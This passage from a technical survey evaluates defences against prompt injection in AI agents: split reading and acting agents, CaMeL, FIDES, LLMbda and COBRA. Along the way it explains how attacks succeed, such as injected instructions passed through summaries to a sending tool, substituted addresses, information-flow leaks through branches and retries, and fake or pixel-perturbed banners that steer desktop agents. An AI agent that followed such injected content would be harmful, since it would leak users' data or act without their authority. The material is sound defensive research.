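Cheng and Tsao ran the 649 attacks on three further configurations. In the JSON-only configuration, a single agent writes its summary in the fixed format but still reads the emails and holds the sending tool. In the two-agent-only configuration, the reading agent passes free text to the acting agent. The full pipeline uses both two agents and the JSON format. The table shows how many attacks succeeded against each configuration.

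| Scenario | Single agent | JSON only | Two agents only | Two agents and JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise 2 emails | 149 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Summarise 10 emails | 211 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Search 10 emails to answer a question | 116 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Search 10 emails; attacker wants budget figures | 173 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 649 | 92 | 2 | 0 |
| Attack success rate | 100% | 14.18% | 0.31% | 0% |

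Dividing the agent was a better defence than changing the format. With JSON only, more than half of the successful attacks stole budget figures from the inbox. Cheng and Tsao attribute the attacks that still succeeded in the third scenario to mailbox search, which mixes trusted and untrusted messages. But with JSON, 14.2% of attacks succeeded in the ten-email summary, which involves no search, compared with 6.0% in the third scenario.

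It is less clear why JSON alone helped so much. A single agent still read the attacker's original wording, persuasive parts included, and held the sending tool. Having to fill in JSON fields may have kept the model on its task. Some of the attacks may also have worked by luck the first time, and would have failed on a second try even with no defence.

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same email can succeed on one run and fail on the next. By keeping only attacks that had succeeded once, Cheng and Tsao kept some that had succeeded by chance. They did not rerun the single agent on the 649 attacks they kept, so its 100% attack success rate follows from the selection and is not a separate measurement. The effect can be large. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) reran 11 attacks that had beaten their divided coding agent, and none of the 55 new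 attempts succeeded.

However, luck can't explain all 649 successes. If each of the 22,899 payloads had had the same 2.83% chance of success, rerunning those 649 would have produced about 18 successes. Yet 92 succeeded against the JSON-only agent, so unless the format made the agent more vulnerable, the selected attacks were stronger than average. Rerunning them against the single agent would probably have produced between 92 and 649 successes. The published improvements, 7.1 times for JSON and 323 times for two agents, are therefore upper estimates.

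The difference between two successes and none is too small to show that JSON adds anything once the agents are separate. If the format made no difference, both successes would still fall in the free-text configuration a quarter of the time by chance. Cheng and Tsao suggest that the fixed fields kept the two remaining attacks from triggering the acting agent, but a second run of the free-text version might also have stopped them.

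### What one agent cannot do and what the system will not do

The experiment bears on two claims that sound alike:

1. The reading agent cannot send email.
2. The system will not send an email that the user did not ask for.

The design guarantees the first, because the reading agent can call only `store_summary`. A test could only reveal that someone had set up the software wrongly.

The second claim is about both agents together, and it does not follow from the tool lists. An injected instruction can reach the sending tool through permitted calls alone, as in the login code example. The reading agent puts the instruction in the summary with `store_summary`, the acting agent fetches the summary with `get_pending_summary`, and the software runs the resulting call to `send_email`.

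The two attacks that still succeeded after the split must have taken this route, since the reading agent had no way to send anything. The other 647 failed because of what the models wrote. The software would have run the acting agent's call in those cases too, if the agent had made one.

Cheng and Tsao make stronger claims for the design. They write that the acting agent "never receives raw injection content regardless of model behavior". The software never passes it the email, but the reading agent can copy the email word for word into the summary, and whether it does depends on the model. They also say that isolation "categorically" blocks the theft of budget figures. But the reading agent sees both the attacker's email and the message with the figures, and it can put the figures and the instruction to send them in one summary. The zero out of 173 in that scenario is a good test result,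 but the software does not guarantee it.

A further rule in the software could turn part of the second claim into a guarantee. For example, the sending tool could accept only addresses the user had typed in the request. Neither agent could then cause mail to be sent to anyone else, although an attacker might still influence what the permitted recipients received. The rule would also prevent the assistant from answering a new correspondent until the user typed the address. Cheng and Tsao do not describe such a check on their sending tool.

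Even the first claim depends on how a developer configures OpenClaw, which has lists of allowed and forbidden tools for each agent. According to its documentation, if an allow list leaves an agent with no tool it can call, OpenClaw stops before sending the prompt to the model. A reading agent whose only tool had failed to load would therefore not run.

OpenClaw's security guide, *Prompt injection*, recommends much the same arrangement as Cheng and Tsao's, in which a reading agent with read-only tools or none passes a summary to the main agent. But it warns that messaging between agents is on by default, and that an empty list of permitted pairs allows every pair. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, messaging would be off by default and an empty list would allow no pairs. A reading agent that could message the acting agent directly would bypass the JSON fields and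 the validator. The guide also notes that opening a separate session for each incoming Gmail message isolates the conversation but leaves the agent with all its tools.

### Who removes the persuasive wording

In the full pipeline, injected content got into 63.7% of the summaries (about 413 of 649), but none of these led to an unauthorised email. Cheng and Tsao attribute this to the summary leaving out the injection's social engineering. A message containing a claim of authority, an invented deadline and the exact call to make might be reduced to a line about the sender wanting a document forwarded. The acting agent then has much less reason to obey.

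This is plausible, but the reading agent does the rewriting after it has read the attacker's text, so the protection is weakest when the attack on that agent succeeds. The agent will probably drop the pressure and the false authority if it treats the email as material to describe. But if it follows the email's instructions, it can write whatever the attacker asks for, including persuasive wording, and the JSON fields will accept it.

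The contest emails did not test this. Their writers wanted a single agent to read the message and call the sending tool, so they had no reason to ask for their text to be copied faithfully into a summary. An attacker who knew that the reader and actor were separate would ask for that. In an adaptive test of another divided system, Hu and colleagues found that the reading agent forwarded the planted text every time.

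In about 236 of the 649 runs, no injected content was found in the summary, so those runs provide little evidence of how the acting agent would respond to an injection. In the other 413 or so, gpt-5-mini ignored injections that another copy of gpt-5-mini had already shortened and rephrased. These runs do not show how it would handle an intact text written to persuade it.

If the validator blocked summaries instead of only auditing them, no summary that matched a pattern would reach the acting agent. Many attacks would probably become harder, because they have to give the acting agent an address for the stolen data. But an attacker can reword the listed phrases, or describe an address without writing it in the usual form. Some attacks might not need an address in the body, if a request to reply to the sender was enough. Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that a summary could evade the patterns and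 still influence the acting agent.

Blocking would also affect legitimate emails, since many contain an email address, such as when a colleague sends a supplier's contact details. If the sender field holds an address, the pattern could match every summary unless the validator exempted that field. The experiment's results include no false-alarm rate for legitimate emails, so the share of a real inbox that the validator would reject is unknown.

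### How much a zero can prove

A zero in a finite test is compatible with a small but real success rate. With *p* again the probability that a single attempt succeeds, the chance that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is down to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the general form of this bound for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the harm being studied. With *n* = 649, the bound is about 0.46%. A system that failed against one such attack in 217 would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score in this test. At that failure rate, an attacker making independent attempts would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once within about 150 emails.

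For the scenario with the budget figures, where *n* is only 173, the bound is 1.7%. The free-text version had two successes in 649, which gives an upper bound of just under 1%.

Even these bounds are valid only if the attacks are independent. Cheng and Tsao removed duplicates by comparing email bodies, which can leave many near-copies. Contestants often revised one text a little at a time, and the overall winner told MSRC that building up prompts step by step worked better than starting with long ones. If the 649 emails were variations on 100 ideas, and all versions of an idea succeeded or failed together, the upper bound would be about 3%.

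The bound also applies only to attacks drawn the same way, from emails that won a level of this contest and then beat a single gpt-5-mini agent. Contestants had tailored their emails closely to the systems they were attacking. One leading team adjusted its attacks to the attention behaviour of the two models, and another entrant imitated the special markers that separate turns in a chat. These techniques may not work against a different model, and none of the contestants knew that a second agent would separate their email from the sending tool.

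An adaptive attacker would target both agents, using one part of the email to persuade the reading agent to pass on a message aimed at the acting agent. Cheng and Tsao list the absence of such attacks as a limitation. Trend Micro had people who could have written them, since entrants from the company finished second and fourth in the contest. Until someone runs that test, the 0.46% is a bound on how often old attacks work on a new design, and a determined attacker's success rate could be far higher.

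Cheng and Tsao also divide the number of successful attacks by the full set of 22,899 payloads, which gives success rates of 0.40% for JSON only and 0.009% for two agents only. They did not run the other 22,250 payloads on these configurations, so the calculation assumes that every attack that failed against the single agent would fail against them too.

That assumption is doubtful. An attack that failed once by chance may succeed on another run. The two-agent version also presents the attacker's request differently, so gpt-5-mini might ignore an instruction in a stranger's email but follow the same instruction when the summarizing agent passes it on as an action item. If only one in a thousand of the untested payloads worked on the two-agent version, they would add about 22 successes and raise the rate from 0.009% to about 0.1%.

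### A task that needs no sending tool

In all four scenarios, the user wants a summary or an answer, so any email the assistant sends is an error. Removing the sending tool from the single agent would have stopped all of these attacks without a second agent or a JSON format. Dividing the assistant becomes worthwhile when a task requires sending email, but the experiment includes no such task.

Cheng and Tsao do not report utility for any configuration, so it is unknown how often the split assistant produced a good summary or whether it would have sent a reply when the user wanted one.

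Answering mail would be a much harder test, because the acting agent would have to follow some of the requests that reach it. A colleague's request for a report and a stranger's request for a login code can produce action items of the same form. The acting agent never sees the emails, so it has to use the reading agent's description to tell the two requests apart.

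## CaMeL: a planner that never reads untrusted data

In Cheng and Tsao's email assistant, the reading agent's summary entered the acting agent's context as text, so it could contain an injected instruction. An older proposal, the dual LLM pattern, prevents this by never showing the acting agent what the reading agent wrote. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, adds a record of where each value came from and a check before every tool call. These additions block attacks that the dual LLM pattern doesn't stop, but they also block many legitimate tasks.

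### Answers handled by reference

The software developer Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, described two models and an ordinary program. The acting agent, his "privileged LLM", takes requests from the user and directs the tools. The reading agent, his "quarantined LLM", processes untrusted content and has no tools. The program, which he calls the controller, stores every piece of untrusted text under a name and gives the acting agent only the name. A request to summarise the latest email then runs as follows:

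1. The acting agent asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The acting agent asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email into the reading agent's prompt and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The acting agent asks the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the controller puts the text on the user's screen.

An injection in the email can change the summary, but the acting agent sees the same two names whatever the email contains. Willison allows one exception, when the reading agent has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then verify that the answer is one of them and pass it on.

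The pattern would have stopped the login code attack described earlier, because the acting agent would never have read the false note. It protects the control flow but not the data flow (the values passed to the tool calls).

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the meeting notes to the address given in a project document. The acting agent sensibly plans to open the document, have the reading agent find the address, and send the notes there. But an attacker has replaced the address in the document with their own. The reading agent returns the attacker's address, the controller stores it, and the sending tool delivers the notes to the attacker.

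Every step of the plan ran as intended. If *v* is the reading agent's answer, the last call is always send(notes, *v*). The attacker can't change the tool or the attachment, but chooses *v*, and therefore who receives the notes. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues pointed out this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, wrote that he had not noticed it in his own design.

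### How CaMeL runs a plan

CaMeL's acting agent is a planner. It receives the user's request and nothing else, and writes the whole task as a program in a restricted version of Python. For the meeting notes, the program might look like this in simplified form:

```
document = read_file("project")
address = ask_reading_agent("Find the address", document, type=Email)
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
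send_email(recipient=address, body=notes)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time and calls the tools. At the second line, it gives the document to the reading agent, which must return a value of the type the planner specified. A value of type `Email` can't hold a paragraph of instructions, but it can hold the attacker's address, so the value still can't be trusted.

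The interpreter also records the provenance of every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which extends the system, describes this record as containing the value's sources and the readers who may see it. Values from the user count as trusted. Values from tools may be trusted or untrusted, sometimes depending on circumstances. For example, the description of a calendar event is trusted only if the user wrote it. A value computed from other values inherits their sources.

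| Value | Where it came from | Trusted |
|---|---|---|
| `document` | A file that other people can edit | No |
| `address` | The reading agent's answer about `document` | No |
| `notes` | A file that the user wrote | Yes |

CaMeL calls these records capabilities. Hardy's capabilities were permissions in themselves, whereas CaMeL's are closer to tags that a policy can consult.

Finally, the interpreter checks the proposed tool call against the policies. Each policy is a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their records, and allows or denies the call. The policy for `send_email` might require a trusted recipient. Since `address` came from the document, the interpreter would block the call or ask the user to approve it, whatever address the reading agent had returned. A second policy could use the list of permitted readers to stop the notes from being sent outside the project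 team, even to an address the user had typed.

CaMeL's design guarantees that no tool call runs unless the records of its arguments satisfy the tool's policy. This guarantee depends on correct labels, suitable policies and an interpreter that tracks every flow. It covers a single agent, not several CaMeL agents that pass messages to each other. The planner must also interpret the request correctly, since a bad plan can satisfy every policy.

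The check also does not depend on whether the address is genuine. If nobody had tampered with the document, the correct address would have the same provenance as the attacker's, so the interpreter would block it too.

Willison mentions that this design can also help protect privacy. The planner never sees the user's documents, so a company that hosts a powerful planning model doesn't see them either. The reading agent's task is easier, so a small model on the user's computer could do it.

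### What the policies stop and what they cost

Two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation on AgentDojo, but neither took over the planner. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes both. In one, the user asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a document, and the attacker had written those instructions. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted the attacker's text in the quotation as a success. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early evaluations of CaMeL and FIDES, a similar Microsoft system, enforcing the systems' policies lowered task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

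Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL with newer models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, three times per task, with the policies off and on. Some attacked runs did not finish, so the last column counts only those that did.

| Model | Policies | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 231 |
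| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 (71%) | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 357 |

Most attacks failed even without policies. In 97 of the 144 pairs of user task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call that would not normally appear in a program written for the user's task. If the user asks for a summary of recent payments, for example, the program contains no call that sends money.

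Two attacks from this group still succeeded, both when the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner had read only the user's request, but it wrote a program with a branch for each tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. Keeping untrusted text away from the planner therefore protects the control flow only if the plan doesn't let that text choose the tools.

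The policies blocked the remaining attacks but nearly halved utility. The size of the loss is uncertain because, with only 16 different tasks, the 95% confidence intervals extend 21 to 27 percentage points either way. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on all 97 AgentDojo tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and their results make the loss more credible.

| Environment | Tasks completed by CaMeL |
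|---|---|
| Workspace | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Slack | 6 of 21 (29%) |
| Travel | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Banking | 6 of 16 (38%) |

All three models completed the same share of banking tasks, which suggests that the policies set the limit there. A more capable model can't complete a payment that the policies forbid. In ten of the travel tasks, however, the policies allowed the program to run and the task failed because the program did the wrong thing, so a better planner would probably help.

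Newer models have also changed the baseline against which CaMeL is measured. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two current models without any defence on 20 banking pairs from AgentDojo, and no attack succeeded. On a fixed test like that, CaMeL cannot improve security and can only reduce utility. But an attacker who knew the design would supply a false value rather than try to change the plan, so the small number of attacks that succeeded with policies off probably understates how much the policies matter.

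### Leaks through branches and retries

A provenance record is only useful if it follows information everywhere it goes, and information can move without a value being copied. Suppose a program sends an email only if a bank balance exceeds some amount. The email reveals that the balance exceeds that amount, even if its text is harmless. CaMeL treats everything inside the branch as secret, so it blocks the email.

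Garby and colleagues found a way round this, based on an example from the 1970s. The program sets two public variables, *a* and *b*, to true. It sets *a* to false if the balance is high. Next, it sets *b* to false if *a* is still true.

| Step | High balance | Low balance |
|---|---|---|
| Test the balance | *a* becomes false, and CaMeL marks it secret | *a* stays true and public |
| Test *a* | Nothing happens | *b* becomes false and stays public |
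| Result | *b* is true and public | *b* is false and public |

The final value of *b* reveals whether the balance is high, but CaMeL treats *b* as public in both cases and would let the program send an email that depends on it. This happens because CaMeL marks a variable only when the program changes it, and when the balance is high, the program leaves *b* unchanged.

A second leak occurs outside the interpreter, in an ordinary Python loop that calls the planner for a new program when one fails. The interpreter then restarts with clean records, even though whether a policy blocked the previous attempt can depend on a secret. Each attempt reveals only one bit, which most systems of this kind tolerate, but the loop allows repeated attempts. If the secret is a whole-dollar balance below about one million, and each attempt halves the range of possible values, 20 attempts are enough to find it.

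To exploit either leak, an attacker has to get the planner to write a suitable program, but the planner normally reads only the user's request. Error messages from failed attempts might let an attacker influence the planner, because they can contain untrusted data. CaMeL censors these messages, but Garby and colleagues note that this gives no formal guarantee. They also found a simpler error: when the interpreter inserted an untrusted value into a text template, it treated the result as trusted.

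Their own system, LLMbda, is a small programming language in which every value and the conversation with the model carry labels. It forbids a program to change public state inside a branch that depends on a secret. In the example, if the balance is high, LLMbda would stop the program at the first step, when the program tries to change *a*. Stopping the program can itself reveal that the balance was high, so the language's guarantee has to allow for runs that never finish.

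The guarantee is a form of noninterference, which means that secret inputs do not affect public results. Take two runs whose inputs differ only in their secrets, and let *μ* and *ν* give the probability of each public result. These probabilities can add up to less than one, because some runs stop early or never end. The theorem states that a third distribution *ω*, also with a total of at most one, satisfies

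*μ*(*x*) ≤ *ω*(*x*) and *ν*(*x*) ≤ *ω*(*x*) for every public result *x*

If both programs always finish, *μ* and *ν* are identical. Otherwise, the distance between them, which is half the sum of their differences, is at most the average probability of not finishing. For example, if a program fails to finish 2% of the time with one secret and 4% with another, the distance is at most 3%.

The theorem holds for every program in the language, including code that a model writes during the run, and assumes nothing about the model's output. Garby and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and their verification includes the interpreter that calls the model. The proof does not cover whether a developer labelled a data source correctly or put the right check in front of a tool. It also treats all data sources as part of the program, which Garby and colleagues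 acknowledge is a simplification.

An explicit command, `endorse`, makes the language usable by letting programs relabel untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsing data can't expose secrets. Endorsement can still let an attacker's value reach a tool, so a reviewer needs to examine each use.

They also moved the retry loop into the language. Their test agent, Randori, first practises on an artificial bank account until its program works, and only then runs it on real data. Failed attempts therefore can't bring an attacker's text back to the planner. On the same banking tasks, Randori completed 75% with GPT-5.2 and 65% with MiMo-v2.5, and two of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models. The comparison with CaMeL is not quite even, since Randori implements only some of CaMeL's policies and may endorse data that CaMeL would block. Without `endorse`, Randori's utility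 with MiMo-v2.5 fell to 54%, still above CaMeL's 38%.

### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each call just before it runs, so a program can read files and use several tools before a policy stops it at the last line. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to find such problems earlier. It converts the planner's program into a finite-state machine, in which each state is a point in the program and each transition is a possible next step. A model checker, a program that searches every path through the machine, then tests rules such as

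AG(send_email is called ⇒ the recipient is trusted)

where AG means "in every state on every path". The program for the meeting notes breaks this rule in its last line. The model checker returns the path that leads there, and CaMeLoT asks the planner to write a new program. No tool has run by then, so there is nothing to undo. A rejection at this stage can't reveal the user's private data either, because the program has not read any.

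The early check replaces only part of the later one. CaMeLoT fully reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies on trusted data for AgentDojo. Others depend on facts that aren't known in advance, such as who has access to a shared file when the program opens it. CaMeLoT treats any source it can't determine beforehand as untrusted and simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about order, which are awkward to express as a check on one call. For example, a rule can forbid a security agent from disconnecting a computer until a human has approved. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans of this general sort, and CaMeLoT caught all seven while a simplified CaMeL caught one. They chose the rules to go beyond CaMeL, so the score shows what CaMeLoT can express but is little evidence of how often such plans occur.

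### FIDES: a planner that may look

CaMeL's planner has to write its program before seeing any data. The program can contain branches, but the planner can't revise it in response to the contents of an email. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible design from Microsoft. Its planner chooses one tool call at a time and may read the results, but reading untrusted data restricts what it can do next.

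FIDES gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything derived even partly from untrusted data becomes untrusted. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

The planner's context has labels too. When a tool returns data less trusted than the context, FIDES hides that data in a variable, as in the dual LLM pattern, and leaves trusted parts of the result visible. The planner can ask a reading agent about the variable or open it. Opening it makes the planner's whole context untrusted, and software then enforces a rule that only a trusted context may call consequential tools. Under a second rule, data may be sent out only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

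Suppose the user asks the assistant to check three emails and create a calendar entry if one requests a meeting. The planner needs to know whether there is a request. FIDES can restrict the reading agent to a yes-or-no answer, which limits an attacker to one bit of influence, and a policy can be set to allow that. A second query then puts the meeting details into a variable that goes straight to the calendar tool without the planner reading them. An attacker could still choose the time and the guests.

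Unlike LLMbda, FIDES deliberately allows some indirect leaks. Someone who can see which tools run may infer something about the data that led to those tools being chosen. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing this would rule out too many useful actions, so their guarantee covers only direct flows of data.

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Against an undivided agent without policies, 152 injections succeeded. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its policies off and none with them on, after the researchers reviewed the benchmark's verdicts by hand. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

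| Environment | Undivided agent, no policies | Undivided agent, policies | FIDES, policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted data recovered much of the utility lost to the policies, except in travel. In travel, the policies already permitted most of the necessary tools, and GPT-4o struggled with the variables. Using OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%.

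The result of zero successful attacks deserves less weight than the guarantee behind it, because Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. The labels therefore matched the attacks perfectly, which no developer can ensure for a real inbox. If an attacker can write to a field that the developer has labelled trusted, FIDES will treat the injection as trusted data.

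### Who writes the rules and who approves the exceptions

Users must write security policies that define which data to trust and which flows to allow, and they must keep those policies up to date. The CaMeL paper lists this among its limitations. Willison doubts that users can do it, since he still finds the permission system of Amazon's cloud service hard to understand after two decades of involvement in application security. Simple rules can also block ordinary work. In the *aiAuthZ* test, a rule that allowed payments only to known recipients blocked a legitimate payment to a new one, and utility fell from 100% to 80%.

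When a policy blocks a call, the usual remedy is to ask the user to approve it. In his 2023 article, Willison predicted that people would learn to click "OK" as quickly as possible. If users can approve blocked calls, the structural guarantee is only as strong as their attention to each request.

Kolluri and colleagues use this to argue for provenance tracking. Many products already ask for approval before every consequential action, because they can't distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. Comparisons of utility usually ignore those interruptions, so they compare an agent that may ask without limit with one that may never ask. Kolluri and colleagues instead counted the approvals needed for the AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential call needed 48.2 on average. Adding labels and policies reduced this to 32.4, and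 FIDES needed 18.8, with similar numbers of tasks completed.

Their own version, Prudentia, tells the planner what the policies are so that it can avoid breaking them. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without any user approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each call. For an email with ten tasks, the user answers one question instead of ten. But that answer carries more risk, because if the email contains an injection, the user has declared it trusted. The experiments simulate a user who approves legitimate calls and would stop malicious ones, so they measure the number of interruptions and not the quality of users' decisions.

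Microsoft has since added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, so developers outside research now have to make these choices about labels and policies.

### Harm through text alone

Some attacks can succeed without a forbidden tool call or data flow. When the user asks for a summary, the reading agent must read the attacker's email, and the user must see the result. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the reading agent return an empty summary. A false summary would pass the same checks. A policy could block the display of anything derived from untrusted text, but then the assistant couldn't summarise email.

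An attacker can also use the text to trick the user into leaking data. Willison describes a summary with instructions to copy a block of encoded text, which contains the user's private data, into a website for some harmless-sounding reward. The software can remove links and images from the summary, but it can't control what the user pastes into a browser.

The same limit explains the two attacks that succeeded against Randori. Both were runs of one case, in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill according to a text file and the attacker has replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. It closely resembles the payment attack in CaMeL's original evaluation, which the CaMeL researchers consider outside their system's scope. Provenance shows that the payment details came from the file, but the user had told the agent to use that file. Without `endorse`, Randori blocks both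 the attack and payment of the genuine bill.

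## Browser and computer agents: false data inside an approved plan

The substituted bill that got past Randori contained false data that the agent's plan required it to use, but no forbidden command. Agents that operate a web browser or a whole desktop are much more exposed to this kind of attack, because nearly every step they take depends on what the screen shows, and strangers write much of that content.

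### A click has no fixed meaning

CaMeL's planner can write its program in advance because its tools have clear names and typed arguments. A call to `send_email` always sends an email, but a call to `click(x, y)` may log in, delete a file or confirm a purchase, depending on what is at that point on the screen. The planner would have to look at the screen to find the coordinates, which could expose it to an attacker's text.

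The planner doesn't know the starting state either. The browser may be closed, or a cookie notice may cover the page. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to desktop agents by having the planner write out every situation it can foresee. CaMeL programs averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches on desktop tasks, compared with 52 lines, 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo's tasks. Roughly half of the steps in the desktop programs were fallbacks that never ran.

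### Writing every branch in advance

The division of roles is the same as in CaMeL, but the reading agent is a model that can interpret screenshots. It runs only when the program calls it with a question. The main questions have restricted answers:

| Question | What the reading agent may return |
|---|---|
| What is on the screen? | A description of limited length |
| Where is a certain element? | Coordinates |
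| Does the description match what the planner expected? | OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN |
| Is the task finished? | Yes or no |

The planner never reads the answers. The program uses them to choose a branch or to aim a click. To deal with a cookie notice, for example, it might contain these lines in simplified form:

```
screen = describe_screen()
if matches(screen, "a cookie notice is visible"):
    button = find("the button that accepts cookies")
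    click(button)
```

The interpreter runs only calls that the planner wrote, whatever the screen shows. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies because a rule about `click` would have nothing meaningful to check. Their results therefore measure the effect of the division alone.

They measured utility on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, of which a program can properly score 339. The table compares undivided agents with divided ones that use the same model to read the screen.

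| Model and tasks | Undivided, one attempt | Divided, one attempt | Divided, several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, all 339 tasks | 60 (18%) | 51 (15%) | 77 (23%) in three |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 109 tasks it solved undivided | 109 | 31 (28%) | 62 (57%) in five |

Foerster and colleagues report that their design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance and improves a small model's by up to 19%. Both figures come from giving the divided system several attempts and the undivided agent only one. With one attempt each, the small model did slightly worse in the divided system than on its own, and the divided system using Claude solved little more than a quarter of the tasks. The Claude comparison also puts the divided system at a disadvantage, because it leaves out any task that only that system could solve.

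The planner affected task success more than the model reading the screen did. Three very different screen-reading models solved between 65% and 68% of one set of tasks within five attempts. In a test of nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12 and the others solved between 4 and 10. Better planners should therefore recover some of the lost utility without weakening the separation.

### Steering a plan down one of its own branches

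An attacker who can't add a step to the program can still influence which of its steps run. In what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, untrusted content makes the reading agent return a false answer, so the program follows a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation.

Their simplest example uses the cookie routine above. An advertiser designs a banner that looks like a cookie notice. The program requests the location of the button that accepts cookies, the reading agent returns a point inside the advertisement, and the click opens the attacker's website. The interpreter allows the click because the planner authorised clicking a cookie button. Because many plans begin with the same routine, the attacker hardly needs to know what the user asked for.

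In a second attack, the researchers adjusted the pixels of a banner on a medical website until the reading agent gave the wrong location for a link elsewhere on the page. The user wanted a database of natural products, but the agent chose a particular drug and gave a plausible explanation. This attack required access to the reading model's internals, which an attacker has when the model is open.

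More serious harm depends more on what the plan already includes. An attacker can redirect a payment only if the user has asked for one and is logged in. The attacker must also supply at least two false answers that fit together, such as one for the recipient and one for the confirmation button. To steal data, the attacker needs a plan that both reads something and sends something.

These conditions make the worst attacks rarer, but the guarantee is weaker than it was for CaMeL's named tools. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out that a misled model can make a planned click hit an unintended target without changing any instruction in the program. The software guarantees that the program clicks only at steps where the plan calls for a click, but not what the click does, and a tool that can press any button on the screen can do most of what the user can.

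### Asking a second model

Foerster and colleagues tested two redundancy defences, in which a second model checks the reading agent's answer. In one, the second model compares the answer with the page's Document Object Model (DOM), the tree of elements the browser uses to draw the page. In the other, a model from a different vendor compares the answer with the screenshot.

| Defence | False cookie notices flagged | False alarms, all legitimate tasks | False alarms, browser tasks |
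|---|---|---|---|
| Check against the DOM | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 | 3 of 8 |
| Added check against the screenshot | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 | 3 of 8 |

The two rows are for different attacks. The DOM check was tested on an ordinary image advertisement, which the page labels as advertising. The screenshot check was tested on an advertisement with its own HTML, which can remove that label from the DOM check's input. Each row covers ten runs, so the true detection rates could be anywhere from about 20% to almost 90%. The pixel attack evaded both checks.

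Most false alarms came from genuine cookie notices, so a stricter check would block more ordinary browsing. Turning on both checks also raised the divided agent's token use from 1.9 to 6.6 times that of the undivided agent (tokens are the units of text that models process). Like the detecting agents described at the start, the checks make an attack harder but don't rule it out.

### Checking what the click does

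Clicking on a website usually makes the browser send a request that identifies the action. For example, approving a loan sends a particular type of request to a particular address, with the loan's number in it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes COBRA, a system that uses these requests to check what the agent does. Before the run, the planner specifies which sites each branch of the plan may contact, which operations it may perform and which values it may send. Ordinary software then compares every outgoing request with the current branch's constraints. If a critical value comes neither from the user nor from a source trusted under the plan, COBRA asks the user for it in advance.

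The researchers also built STEER-Bench, a set of 101 tasks for testing branch steering. Attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an undivided agent, 89.5% against a plain dual LLM agent and never against COBRA. Planning in advance therefore gave very little protection by itself. COBRA's result is less informative, because an attack counted as successful only if it broke the constraints in force, which COBRA is built to enforce. The result shows that the enforcement works, but it is weaker evidence that the planner chose the right constraints.

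In a test on WASP, a benchmark of injections against web agents, COBRA's protection depended on how much detail it had about the permitted sites. With only a list of those sites, it stopped the five attacks that contacted other sites but none of the 14 that misused a permitted one. With a description of each site's operations, it stopped all 19. Two more attacks depended on the wording of a comment that the agent was allowed to post, so no check on requests could detect them.

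On STEER-Bench, COBRA kept 97% of the plain dual LLM agent's utility, but that agent was already less useful than an undivided one. On 361 desktop tasks with up to five attempts each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as a single agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA.

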